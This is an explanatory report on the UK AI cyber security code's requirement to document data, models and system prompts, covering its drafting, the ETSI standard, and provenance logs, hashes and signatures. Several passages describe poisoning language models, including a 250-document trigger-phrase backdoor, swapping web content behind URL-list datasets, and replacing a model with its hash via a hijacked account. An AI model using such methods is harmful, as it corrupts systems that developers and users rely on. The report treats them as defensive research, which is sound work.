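# The UK code's requirement to document AI data, models and system prompts

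## AI documentation before the UK proposal of May 2024

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code sets voluntary security requirements for organisations that build or run AI systems. Its 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models. Under Principle 8, "Document your data, models and prompts", developers record how they designed a system, where its training data came from and how its system prompts changed, and they publish digital fingerprints of the model files they pass to others.

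The heading of the Code's Principle 8 comes word for word from security guidelines published in November 2023. Those guidelines recommend document formats that researchers proposed in 2018 for reasons that had little to do with attackers.

### Terms used in the Code

DSIT divides responsibility among several roles, three of which matter here. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator deploys one in its own infrastructure, or does so for a client under contract. A Data Custodian controls who may use the data behind a system and keeps that data intact. One organisation can hold more than one role. For example, a bank that trains and runs a fraud detector is both Developer and System Operator. Principle 8 applies mainly to Developers. The Code does not cover academics who build systems purely for research, with no plan to deploy them.

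The Code uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a possibility. Developers shall keep an audit trail of the system's design, should log changes to its system prompts, and may show that log to operators and users. A company must meet the requirements to claim that it follows the Code, but it need not follow the recommendations.

An audit trail is a dated record from which a later reader can work out who did what and when. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, such as what tone to use or which subjects to avoid. Editing the system prompt can change the product's behaviour for every user without changing the model file, so a log of model versions alone would not record the edit.

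Data poisoning means planting malicious material in training data to change how the model behaves. Developers who train on public web pages are exposed to it because they do not control those pages. According to DSIT, they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the value changes. A developer can publish the hash of a model file, and an operator who downloads the file can compute its hash and compare the two. If they differ, the operator does not have the file that the developer released.

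### Datasheets and model cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for the datasets behind machine learning. They wrote a list of questions in seven groups:

- **Motivation:** why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it.
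- **Composition:** what it contains and in what quantity, its known errors, and any confidential or sensitive material.
- **Collection process:** how and when the creators acquired the data, and whether the people in it knew and consented.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- **Uses:** which tasks the dataset suits and which it does not.
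- **Distribution:** who may have it, and under what licence.
- **Maintenance:** who looks after it, how corrections reach users and what happens to old versions.

They were concerned about bias and about accidental misuse by people who did not know what a dataset contained. They cited three commercial gender classifiers that made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women, and a hiring system that Amazon abandoned because it amplified gender bias. Practitioners trying to fix such faults often look at the dataset first, but they struggle to find the cause without a record of how it was assembled.

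Gebru and colleagues stated explicitly that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions, or as proof of what a dataset contains. This makes datasheets an awkward fit for security, since Principle 8 centres on the provenance of training data. Some of the questions would still help an investigator, such as whether the dataset depends on outside web pages that might change and whether an archived copy exists. Gebru and colleagues also opposed automating the answers, because they wanted dataset creators to stop and reflect. For an audit trail, however, a web address and time that a script stores at download are more useful than a thoughtful paragraph written six months later.

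The researchers tested their datasheet questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also removed questions explicitly about regulatory compliance. They acknowledged that a datasheet always takes time to write and can create legal risk for its owner, including the accidental release of proprietary information. A developer who follows Principle 8 faces the same demands on time and the same legal risk.

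Later in 2018, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues) described the model card, a document of one or two pages meant to accompany a released model and complement a datasheet. It has nine sections: model details (developer, date, version, type, licence), intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The core of the proposal is the quantitative analyses, in which developers would report error rates separately for different groups of people and for combinations of attributes such as age and sex, because an average can hide a high error rate for one group.

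"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes example cards for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. When the smile detector judged that someone was smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other card compares two versions of the toxicity classifier. The earlier version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the later one performed more evenly. The paper concludes that each new release needs an updated card, which is the part of its proposal closest to an audit trail.

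The model card proposal is weak on training data. Mitchell and colleagues noted that this section "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they allowed a minimal description where the data is proprietary. In their own card for the toxicity classifier, they wrote only that the data is proprietary and consists of comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labelled by crowdworkers. They also acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the person who fills it in, and suggested outside audits and adversarial testing as complements.

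Neither model cards nor datasheets have a field for known attacks or file hashes. Appel (2025) reviewed the literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, concluded that the existing standards leave security out, and proposed adding a security section to both. That conclusion is fair for model cards but a little harsh on datasheets, which include questions about outside sources and old versions.

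### Documentation as a security measure

*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), moved the focus from fairness to security. Agencies from many other countries co-published the guidelines, and CISA (2023) stressed in its announcement that they cover all types of AI system, not only the most advanced.

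The agencies tell providers to document how they create, operate and manage their models, datasets and system prompts over the whole life cycle. The documentation should include this security-relevant information: the sources of training data (including fine-tuning data and human feedback), intended scope and limitations, guardrails (limits on what the system may output), cryptographic hashes or signatures, retention time, suggested review frequency, and potential failure modes.

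They recommend existing formats (model cards, data cards and software bills of materials) only as "useful structures", and provide no template. A data card is a lightweight datasheet, like the one Google released with its Open Images dataset. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. A developer who filled in a model card and a full datasheet as originally designed would have covered only part of the list.

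| Item in the 2023 guidelines | Model card | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Yes, but the developer may withhold detail | Yes |
| Intended scope and limitations | Yes | Yes |
| Guardrails | Partly (risk mitigations during development) | No |
| Hashes or signatures | No | No |
| Retention time | No | Only for data about people |
| Review frequency | No | Partly (how often the dataset changes) |
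| Potential failure modes | Partly (performance by group and condition) | Partly (known errors and noise) |
| System prompts | No | No |

The agencies justify the documentation passage only on grounds of transparency and accountability, but other parts of the guidelines show that responding to an attack depends on records made beforehand. NCSC and CISA want developers to compute and share hashes of model files and datasets as soon as training ends, so that the systems that load a model can validate it. They want version control over models, data and prompts, so that an organisation can return to a known good state after a compromise. They also want providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, to use when responding to an incident.

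The same agencies also count prompts, documentation and logs among the assets to protect, because access to them can help an attacker. The guidelines leave open how much of the record a developer should share, and with whom, which is a separate question from whether to keep it.

NCSC and CISA wrote all of this as plain statements addressed to "you", the provider. They did not rank the items or divide them among roles. The Code later introduced the sorting into "shall", "should" and "may". DSIT based its May 2024 draft on the guidelines, as it explained in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*.

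### What developers documented in 2022 and 2023

Most developers of public models did not use the formats that the agencies were recommending. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share models and datasets. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. The paper also gives a figure of 44.2%, which does not match its own counts. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found non-empty cards for about 40% of models and 28% of datasets in July 2022.

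Popular models did much better. Those with a card accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so a typical download did come with some documentation. What the cards contained is another matter. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card included:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
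| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most cards had a training section, but only about a third of these sections discussed the training data; more of them listed settings such as batch size. These figures suggest that roughly a quarter of cards, and about one model in ten, had a training section that described the data. More than four in five cards omitted limitations, which NCSC and CISA list by name.

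In *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) examined 159,132 models collected in February 2023 and found that 14% had a machine-readable tag naming a training dataset. This often-quoted figure leaves out models whose developers named the data only in ordinary text. The researchers also read the cards of 389 heavily downloaded models by hand and found that 226 (58%) gave some information about their data, but only 143 of those used the tag. If the tag missed the same proportion across all models, the true rate would be about 22%. I would guess that the rate is lower for obscure models, but the researchers did not check those by hand.

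Documentation can also name a dataset without giving readers access to it. In the hand-read sample, the documentation for 72 models mentioned data without linking to it. The card for one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, describes 40 gigabytes of web text that the company never released. An investigator who suspected poisoning could learn from such a card that the data came from the web but could not check the pages.

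Dataset cards were also more complete for popular datasets than for obscure ones. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) found that, among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had every section that Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

Appel suggests that developers left so much out because of the effort involved and low awareness of security. In one interview study that she cites, 24% of machine learning practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers named, including poisoning. The effort of writing is perhaps the weaker explanation. When a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models as part of the study by Liang and colleagues, each took about 40 minutes. However, that is the time needed to write up what is already known, and reconstructing the origin of millions of scraped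 pages after training is a far bigger job. Automation may help, since in the same study a model-building tool had generated text for 542 of the 639 cards' sections on environmental impact.

Coverage has changed since then. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found card files for 66.4% of models in September 2026 but did not check what the files contained.

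All these figures describe public pages on one website, where many uploads are experiments that nobody intends to deploy. A company may keep thorough internal records and publish none of them, and an internal record would satisfy the Code's mandatory requirement for an audit trail. The researchers also looked for the fields of a model card or dataset card, not for hashes or logs of prompt changes, so their counts give no baseline for either.

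## The draft of 2024, the Code of 2025 and the European standard

DSIT consulted on its draft from 15 May to 9 August 2024. Principle 8 of the draft added little to the 2023 guidelines. It repeated their list of security-relevant information item for item and made it a recommendation. The final Code of January 2025 also requires developers to publish hashes of the model files they hand over and to record where their public training data came from. It adds the principle's first provision on system prompts, but this is only a recommendation.

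### From the draft to the final text

Only one of the four provisions in the draft's Principle 8 was mandatory. Provision 8.1 required developers to keep an audit trail of their model's design and their plans for maintaining it after release. Two others recommended that developers include the listed information in that record (8.1.1) and take particular care to document complex parts of the system that might cause unexpected security problems, including software dependencies and configurations (8.1.2). The fourth, which is sensible but unrelated to documentation, recommended keeping unnecessary metadata out of the model's outputs because an attacker might use it to refine an attack (8.2).

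None of the four mentioned prompts, although the principle's title did. Prompts appeared elsewhere in the draft, in a general duty to keep an audit trail (2.2) and in a list of example assets under 5.1. In the glossary, DSIT defined a prompt as an input, often a question, that the system processes before it responds. That sounds more like something a user types than a developer's standing instructions.

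| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail of design and maintenance plans | 8.1, shall (model design) | 8.1, shall (system design) |
| Sharing the documentation with System Operators and Data Custodians | No provision under Principle 8 | 8.1, should |
| List of security-relevant information | 8.1.1, should | 8.1.1, should (without hashes) |
| Hashes | 8.1.1, should (hashes or signatures) | 8.1.2, shall (hashes only) |
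| Complexity and software dependencies | 8.1.2, should | No provision under Principle 8 |
| Public training data | 7.3.1, shall validate; 7.3.2, should monitor the source | 8.2, shall document; 8.2.1, should include URL, date and time |
| Prompts | 2.2, shall (general audit trail) | 2.3, shall (general audit trail); 8.3, should (log of changes) |
| Metadata in outputs | 8.2, should limit | No provision under Principle 8 |

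The change from "model design" to "system design" in 8.1 means the audit trail now has to cover design decisions that leave the model file unchanged, because a finished product usually combines the model with a system prompt, filters and connections to other software. DSIT gave no reason for the change, but it had already said in the introduction to the draft that much of an AI system's complexity lies outside the model.

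According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), respondents wanted the provision to focus on releasing hashes so that recipients could check that a component was authentic, and their feedback also prompted the change from "should" to "shall". The new requirement covers only components that a developer makes available to others, so a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access over the internet does not seem to have to release a hash for it. DSIT also removed the words "or signatures" without explaining why.

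The draft required developers and data controllers (whom DSIT later renamed Data Custodians) to validate that public training data would not compromise their security. The Code instead requires developers to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they use it in the model. This duty is weaker because recording the source of a web page is much easier than vouching for its contents. It is also more realistic, given DSIT's view that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training. Principle 5 of the Code still requires data to be checked and sanitised.

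The required level of detail is less clear. Under 8.2, developers shall document where the data came from. Under 8.2.1, the documentation "should include at a minimum" the source, such as the URL of the scraped page, and the date and time of collection. DSIT therefore both requires and recommends documenting the source, and uses "at a minimum" in a recommendation. A developer who writes that the data came from a named public web archive, was downloaded in March 2024 and was used in the first stage of training probably satisfies 8.2 without listing any page addresses. But DSIT recommends recording addresses and times so that developers can find out whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data, and a one-line entry would rarely give them enough information to do so.

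The documentation requirements for licensed and private data are even lighter. The recommended list in 8.1.1 and the general audit trail in 2.3 cover such data, but no provision sets out what a developer must record about it.

DSIT removed two of the draft's recommendations from Principle 8. It cut the one on software dependencies without comment, although Principle 5 now requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets, including the dependencies between them. It replaced the one on metadata with a new recommendation under Principle 9 to check that outputs do not let people reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data.

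### Whether developers must log prompt changes

The Code requires developers ("shall", 2.3) to create an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts". It only recommends ("should", 8.3) that they keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works.

Provisions 2.3 and 8.3 can be reconciled, but the reading is strained. DSIT may have meant 2.3 as a broad duty that a developer could meet by, say, keeping a copy of the system prompt used in each release, and 8.3 as a recommendation to keep a fuller record of every edit. But managing a prompt over its lifecycle consists largely of changing it, so an audit trail without the changes would omit most of that work. Principle 5 also counts against this reading, because it requires developers to have processes for version control of their assets. The draft named prompts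 as an example of an asset, although DSIT cut that list from the final provision.

A developer who logs every change complies with both provisions, so they do not strictly contradict each other. A developer who wants to claim compliance would be wise to treat the log as mandatory, though an auditor would struggle to fault one who does the minimum and cites 8.3.

In the draft, the audit trail covered the "creation, operation, and life cycle management" of models, datasets and prompts. In Provision 2.3 of the Code, it covers "the operation, and lifecycle management". The loss of "creation", which left a stray comma, looks like an editing accident. It probably matters little, because DSIT's definition of the AI life cycle in the consultation document starts at inception and includes design and training.

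DSIT also made a more useful change by expanding the stated purpose of this audit trail. It had listed only support for data preparation in the draft, but added security auditing and incident response in the Code, so auditors and investigators are now among the intended readers.

### The consultation on Principle 8

DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 102 respondents who answered the question on Principle 8, 87% supported its inclusion, 6% opposed it and 7% did not know. Support for each of the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

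These figures are weak evidence of support for the final wording. Respondents commented on a version of Principle 8 with no prompt log, no compulsory hashes and no record of public training data. DSIT tested the updated Code with what it called "close stakeholders" in industry and government but published no figures from the test. Each trade association also counted as one response, however many members it represented.

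Forty-six respondents commented on the principle in writing, of whom 41 supported it and 5 opposed it. DSIT described a theme as frequently cited if at least 15% of respondents to a question raised it. Three themes met that threshold: changes to the list in 8.1.1, additional provisions, and changes to how DSIT had framed the principle. Fewer respondents wanted a different title, changes to other provisions or more guidance, or complained that the principle was too burdensome. If DSIT calculated the 15% from the 46 who commented, at most six called the principle too burdensome. DSIT did not report what they found burdensome.

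The consultation produced no estimate of the cost either. When DSIT asked organisations whether the whole Code would have financial or other effects on them, 62% of the 65 that answered said yes, but very few supplied figures. DSIT replied, also without figures, that a successful attack would cost more than good security.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a society for engineers, was one of several professional bodies that published their submissions. In its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI*, the IET supported the principle and wanted developers to document complexity under provision 8.1.2 in enough detail to allow regression testing (re-running old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken). DSIT instead deleted the provision. The IET also warned that many people, particularly in smaller firms, would not know what a "prompt" was. This was a fair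 point, since the draft used the word in the principle's title but not in the provisions beneath it.

In its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), the accountancy body ACCA stressed version control and asked for documentation that non-experts could follow. It was concerned that the only employee who understands a system might leave. The new prompt log partly meets the request for version control. Principle 8 does not require documentation that non-experts can follow, so a developer could comply with a log that only its own engineers can read.

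BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, answered the question on Principle 8 with only "Yes". Its main objection was that the Code would be voluntary. BCS's *Cyber Security of AI Call for views* (2024) recommends making the Code mandatory, and the chair of its security group argued that a substantial part of the market would ignore a voluntary one. According to the trade association techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code. They also objected that a document containing requirements is a standard rather than a code.

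DSIT kept the Code voluntary and gave reasons for most of its changes to Principle 8. It made sharing documentation a "should" because of the "potential complexities" that some developers might face, but did not name any. It added the prompt log because respondents asked for one, and mentioned data poisoning to show why the provisions matter for AI in particular.

DSIT responded to requests for more detail by commissioning a separate implementation guide rather than adding finer sub-provisions. One reason it gave was that a majority had found the draft detailed enough, but only 45% of the 107 respondents to that question had said so, while 32% disagreed and 23% did not know.

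Some provision numbers in the government response do not match those in the Code, which was published on the same day. The response lists the new provisions on training data as 7.3 and 7.3.1, under the principle on supply chains. In the Code, they are 8.2 and 8.2.1, and 7.3 is about re-running evaluations on released models. The response also describes 8.2 as the provision on prompt logs, and says that DSIT "amended" 8.3, which did not exist in the draft. The most likely explanation is that DSIT moved the training-data provisions late in the process and did not fully update its commentary.

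### The form that DSIT decided against

Before the consultation, DSIT had considered a different way to get documentation to customers. AI developers would have completed a guide, similar to a model card for security, describing what they had done to secure their product, and passed it on to customers.

DSIT rejected the idea after talking to stakeholders because it would burden organisations, might expose them to legal liability, and would not necessarily improve security practice more than a code would. DSIT added that it remained committed to transparency and invited suggestions. Of the 98 respondents who gave a view on its analysis of the alternatives, 64% agreed with it, but that question covered seven options, including regulation and certification. DSIT listed support for mandatory requirements as a frequent theme among those who disagreed, and reported no comments on the form.

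The objection about burden is not very convincing. A developer who follows Principle 8 has already written down the system's design, data sources, limitations and guardrails, so copying the relevant parts into a form would take little extra work. Liability is a more serious objection, because a customer could later hold the developer to a written statement. Gebru and colleagues had warned of legal risk in their proposal for datasheets. The doubt about effectiveness is reasonable, but DSIT cited no evidence for it.

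The Code provides no documentation form, and it places uneven duties on operators and developers. It requires a System Operator that chooses a poorly documented model to be able to justify that choice in writing and to share the justification with its users (7.2 and 7.2.2). It only recommends that the model's developer make its documentation available to the operator (8.1). An operator can ask for more in a contract, but a small firm buying from a large AI company has little leverage.

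Developers must tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve themselves and give them the hashes of any model components they pass on.

### From the Code to a European standard

DSIT always intended to turn the Code into an international standard. It chose the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which has more than 900 member organisations, because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification on 23 April 2025, less than three months after the Code. By ETSI's count, the specification has 72 separate items under the Code's 13 principles.

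That specification, TS 104 223, is the first edition of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its Principle 8 keeps the Code's provisions but renumbers them (8.1 became 5.2.4-1, for example). ETSI dropped "your" from the principle's title and changed "may" to "can" in the provision on developers showing the prompt log to operators and users, though neither word creates a duty. ETSI also added a definition of a system prompt as predefined instructions that guide a model's behaviour, which partly answers the IET's complaint.

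The second edition is a full European standard, EN 304 223. National standards organisations voted on it between September and December 2025, and ETSI adopted it on 8 December. Principle 8 and the general duty to keep an audit trail are the same in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as in the April specification, so both editions contain the mismatch over prompt logs. The text is still so close to its source that the definition of end-users refers to "the voluntary Code".

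In April, ETSI listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying the specification, including a general standard for information security and guidance from Google, Cisco and Amazon. In December it moved them to a list of optional reading, so an organisation can conform to the European standard without following any of them. This makes it easier to say what conformity involves.

Under the new status, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. Estonia's did so within weeks, and Slovenia's followed in 2026 with its own edition of ETSI's standard. ETSI said in an announcement carried by IoT Insider that the national vote strengthens the standard's authority "across global markets". During the consultation, however, one techUK member had thought the US and China very unlikely to accept a standard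 from a European body. ETSI also refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess a system against the standard. That gives customers and auditors something more concrete to put in a contract than a government code.

None of this makes Principle 8 compulsory. A "shall" in the standard binds only organisations that choose to claim conformity or have agreed to it in a contract. Under EU law, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with a law only if the European Commission has cited the standard in support of that law. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation in its catalogue entry for EN 304 223. The standard mentions the EU's AI Act mainly to explain how its roles correspond to those in the Act; a Developer, for example, can be a "provider". In the UK, DSIT said in 2024 that it would monitor uptake of the Code and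 keep regulation under consideration.

DSIT also promised to update the Code to mirror the finished standard. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) said the update was coming soon. In May 2026, DSIT's web page for the Code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, still described it as a future step, and no revised Code or later edition of the standard appears to have followed. The delay makes no practical difference to Principle 8, because copying ETSI's wording would change only the title, the numbering and one use of "may".

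## How the recommended records work and where they fail

The implementation guide that DSIT commissioned gives example measures for each provision. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, wrote it, and officials from DSIT and NCSC reviewed each draft. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, applies the measures to four scenarios:

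- **Chatbot app:** an organisation such as a shop, hospital or local council builds a chatbot on another company's large language model (LLM), which it reaches over the internet.
- **Fraud detection model:** a mid-size software company takes an openly available model, trains it further on transaction data and hosts the result.
- **LLM platform:** a technology company develops its own LLM and sells access to it.
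- **Open-access LLM:** a small organisation develops an LLM for a specific use, such as contract negotiation, and releases it for anyone to download.

| Record | Chatbot app | Fraud detection model | LLM platform | Open-access LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and maintenance (8.1) | How the team monitors the app and uses feedback | Design decisions, test results, retraining schedule | The same, plus all fine-tuning | Automatic log of training runs and releases |
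| Security information (8.1.1) | Prompts, reference data, safeguards, failure scenarios | The same for training data, plus a model card | As for fraud detection | Published model card and signed AI bill of materials |
| Hashes (8.1.2) | Not applicable | Given to clients who receive the model | Kept internally, and given to partners such as cloud resellers | Published for each version |
| Public data (8.2, 8.2.1) | URLs and times for reference data | Origin, URLs, dates and preprocessing | Scrapers used, times, checks for poisoning | URL and time with every contribution |
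| Configuration changes (8.3) | All changes to prompts and connection settings | Changes to parameters and weights | As for fraud detection | Open log with contributor IDs |

These are only examples, and developers can meet the provisions in other ways.

The chatbot's developer did not train the model, so its data records cover the reference documents the chatbot looks up to answer questions. Principle 8 mentions only training data, but including reference documents is sensible because a poisoned one can affect answers as soon as the chatbot retrieves it. The LLM platform's entry for configuration changes is less helpful. Sotiropoulos refers platform developers to the fraud detection example, which covers parameters and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but not system prompts. For system prompts, platform developers have to rely on the general advice that precedes the four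 examples.

### Bills of materials

Model cards and AI bills of materials appear only among the guide's example measures. Principle 8 itself mentions neither, so a developer can comply without them.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system, with their versions and licences. If a supplier announces that version 2.1 of a dataset contained malicious files, an operator with a list for each of its systems can search them all for that version instead of asking every team. Model cards are harder to search because they are meant for human readers. But a bill of materials is only as detailed as its entries, so one that names a dataset can show that a system depends on it, but not which web pages the dataset contains.

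The guide is inconsistent about whether the method is ready. Sotiropoulos notes that ordinary software bills of materials do not cover models or datasets, calls the AI version an "emerging field", and advises developers to rely on their existing development tools and file hashes in the meantime. Yet in the same part of the guide, the fraud detection company writes its own AI bill of materials and checks it with a script, and the open-access developer publishes a signed one in the CycloneDX format.

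### Tracing an altered web page

The log of URLs and collection times is meant to help developers check whether they collected a page after an attacker had altered it. In a hypothetical case, a home electronics forum announces in September that an attacker controlled its page on resetting routers from 3 to 9 March and added a link to malware. A developer who trained an LLM on web pages that spring looks up the page in the log. If the only entry is for 20 February, the scraper visited before the attack. If the entry is for 5 March at 14:10, the developer probably has the altered page.

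The log alone cannot show whether the scraper collected the altered text. The forum's dates may be estimates, the attacker may have shown the altered text only to some visitors, or the scraper may have received an older copy from a cache. Some logs also give the time when someone listed a page rather than when the developer downloaded it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines datasets that consist of lists of URLs, from which each user downloads the content themselves. An attacker can change the content between the listing and the download. The paper proposes that the dataset's maintainers attach a hash of the content as they first collected it, so that anyone who downloads it later can check for changes.

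A hash would help the router investigation too. Suppose the developer's scraper computed a hash of each page on arrival and stored it with a copy of the page, and the forum's owner still has both the clean and the altered version. The developer hashes the owner's two files and compares:

| Hash of the stored copy | What the developer learns |
|---|---|
| Matches the altered version | The scraper collected the attacker's page |
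| Matches the clean version | The scraper collected the original page |
| Matches neither | Someone has to read the stored copy |

The last result would be common, because many pages contain adverts, dates or comments that change between visits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their proposal, since a harmless edit also changes the hash. The stored copy is therefore more useful than its hash, because the developer can search it for the malicious link. The hash shows that nobody has changed the copy since collection. Principle 8 does not mention keeping either.

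Developers who use Common Crawl, a free public archive of billions of web pages, can get all of this from the archive. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) shows a sample record with the page's URL, the collection time to the second, a hash and the website's full response. Common Crawl's plain-text files, which contain only the words extracted from each page, also include the URL and date. Daft's *Common Crawl* documentation shows that a 2025 crawl still had both.

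The hash in Merity's sample uses SHA-1, an old function, and researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Common Crawl also cuts off very large pages (at 1 MiB until March 2025 and 5 MiB since), and the hash of a shortened copy will not match that of the full page. Other archives in the same format may have no hashes, because ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017) requires the date but not the hash.

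Tracing an attack requires knowing when Common Crawl visited the page. A developer who logs only the day they downloaded the archive cannot compare the visit date with the dates of the attack.

### How filtering and mixing break the link

Developers usually alter the pages they collect before training on them. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes an open training dataset whose pipeline strips repeated openings and endings, removes duplicate sentences within each page, and discards pages in which more than 75% of sentences are duplicates. It then packs pages from the same website together into training examples. After these steps, the hash of the original page no longer matches anything in the training data, and one example may contain text from several URLs.

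Removing duplicates across sources can hide a page from anyone searching the dataset by URL. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process in which developers compare documents across the whole data mixture and, when two are nearly identical, delete the one that ranks lower on source priority and quality. Suppose another website had copied the forum's router page on 6 March, including the malware link. The developer might delete the forum's version and keep the copy. A search of the final dataset for the forum's URL would then find nothing, even though the attacker's text is still there. To avoid this, the developer would have to record which document replaced each one they deleted.

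Developers can preserve much of the link. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed for auditing. Its developers joined documents end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words), so one window can hold the end of one page and the start of another. But they put the documents in a reproducible order, which should let an auditor work out which ones the model trained on and when. An auditor needs this because the model trained on only 89% of the data, so a page could be in the dataset but not have been used in training. The developers relied on datasets that other people had filtered, so an auditor would also need those people's records to trace a page back to the web.

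Tools that automate this are immature. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents software that tracks individual records and tokens from their source into a training dataset. The software could read only pages in the format used by Wikipedia, though support for Common Crawl was planned, and it tracked only one step from raw data to final output.

### Why a summary by dataset is too coarse

Documenting only whole datasets would save developers much of this work, but it may not be enough, because an attacker may need very few pages to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to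 produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

By comparison, a real summary in *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for industrial procurement, has a table of data sources with one row for "filtered open web", at about 25 billion tokens. The table lists the cutoff date and deduplication details as unavailable. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, which would be less than 0.002% of that row. Nobody could tell from the row whether the data included a particular page.

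A page-level log can show only that a page was in the data. The single altered page in the router example is far short of 250, so it probably would not plant a backdoor of this kind, though it might still teach the model a bad link. The developer would have to test the model to find out. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

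### Computing and checking a hash

For hashes of model files, Sotiropoulos suggests SHA-256, a function whose values people usually write as 64 characters. The value for the text "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. For an open-access LLM, the process has four steps:

1. The developer runs a SHA-256 program on the finished model file.
2. The developer publishes the value, with the version number, on the site that hosts the model, on its own website and in its code repository.
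3. An operator downloads the model file and runs a SHA-256 program on it.
4. The operator compares the result with the published value. If even one character differs, the operator should not use the file. The cause may be tampering or just a faulty download.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the developer computed the hash. If an attacker poisoned the training data in March and the developer hashed the finished model in June, every operator who checked the poisoned model would still get a match.

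A matching hash also doesn't prove who made the file, unless the operator got the hash by a trusted route. An attacker who takes over the developer's account on a hosting site can replace both the model and the hash beside it, and the two will match. Publishing the hash in three places, as Sotiropoulos recommends, protects against this, but only for operators who check more than one of them.

### What a signature adds

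A digital signature ties the file to the holder of a private key. The developer signs the file with that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls only the hosting account can publish a new hash but cannot produce a valid signature.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for signing models. A released model usually consists of several files, including weights, configuration and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. The developer lists all the files with a hash for each, then signs the list. The operator checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. The check fails if someone has swapped the configuration file, even if the weights are unchanged.

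The operator still needs to know whose public key it is. If the developer uses a bare key or a self-issued certificate, both of which the format allows, the operator has to get the key by a trusted route, as it would a plain hash. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the operator instead checks the signature against a claimed identity and the service that confirms it, according to the project's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* adds that a public log records each signing event, which could help a developer notice signatures that someone else made in its name.

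The Code requires only hashes. A signed list contains them, so publishing one probably meets the requirement. But neither hashes nor signatures show whether a model is poisoned, so a developer can sign a poisoned model without knowing it.

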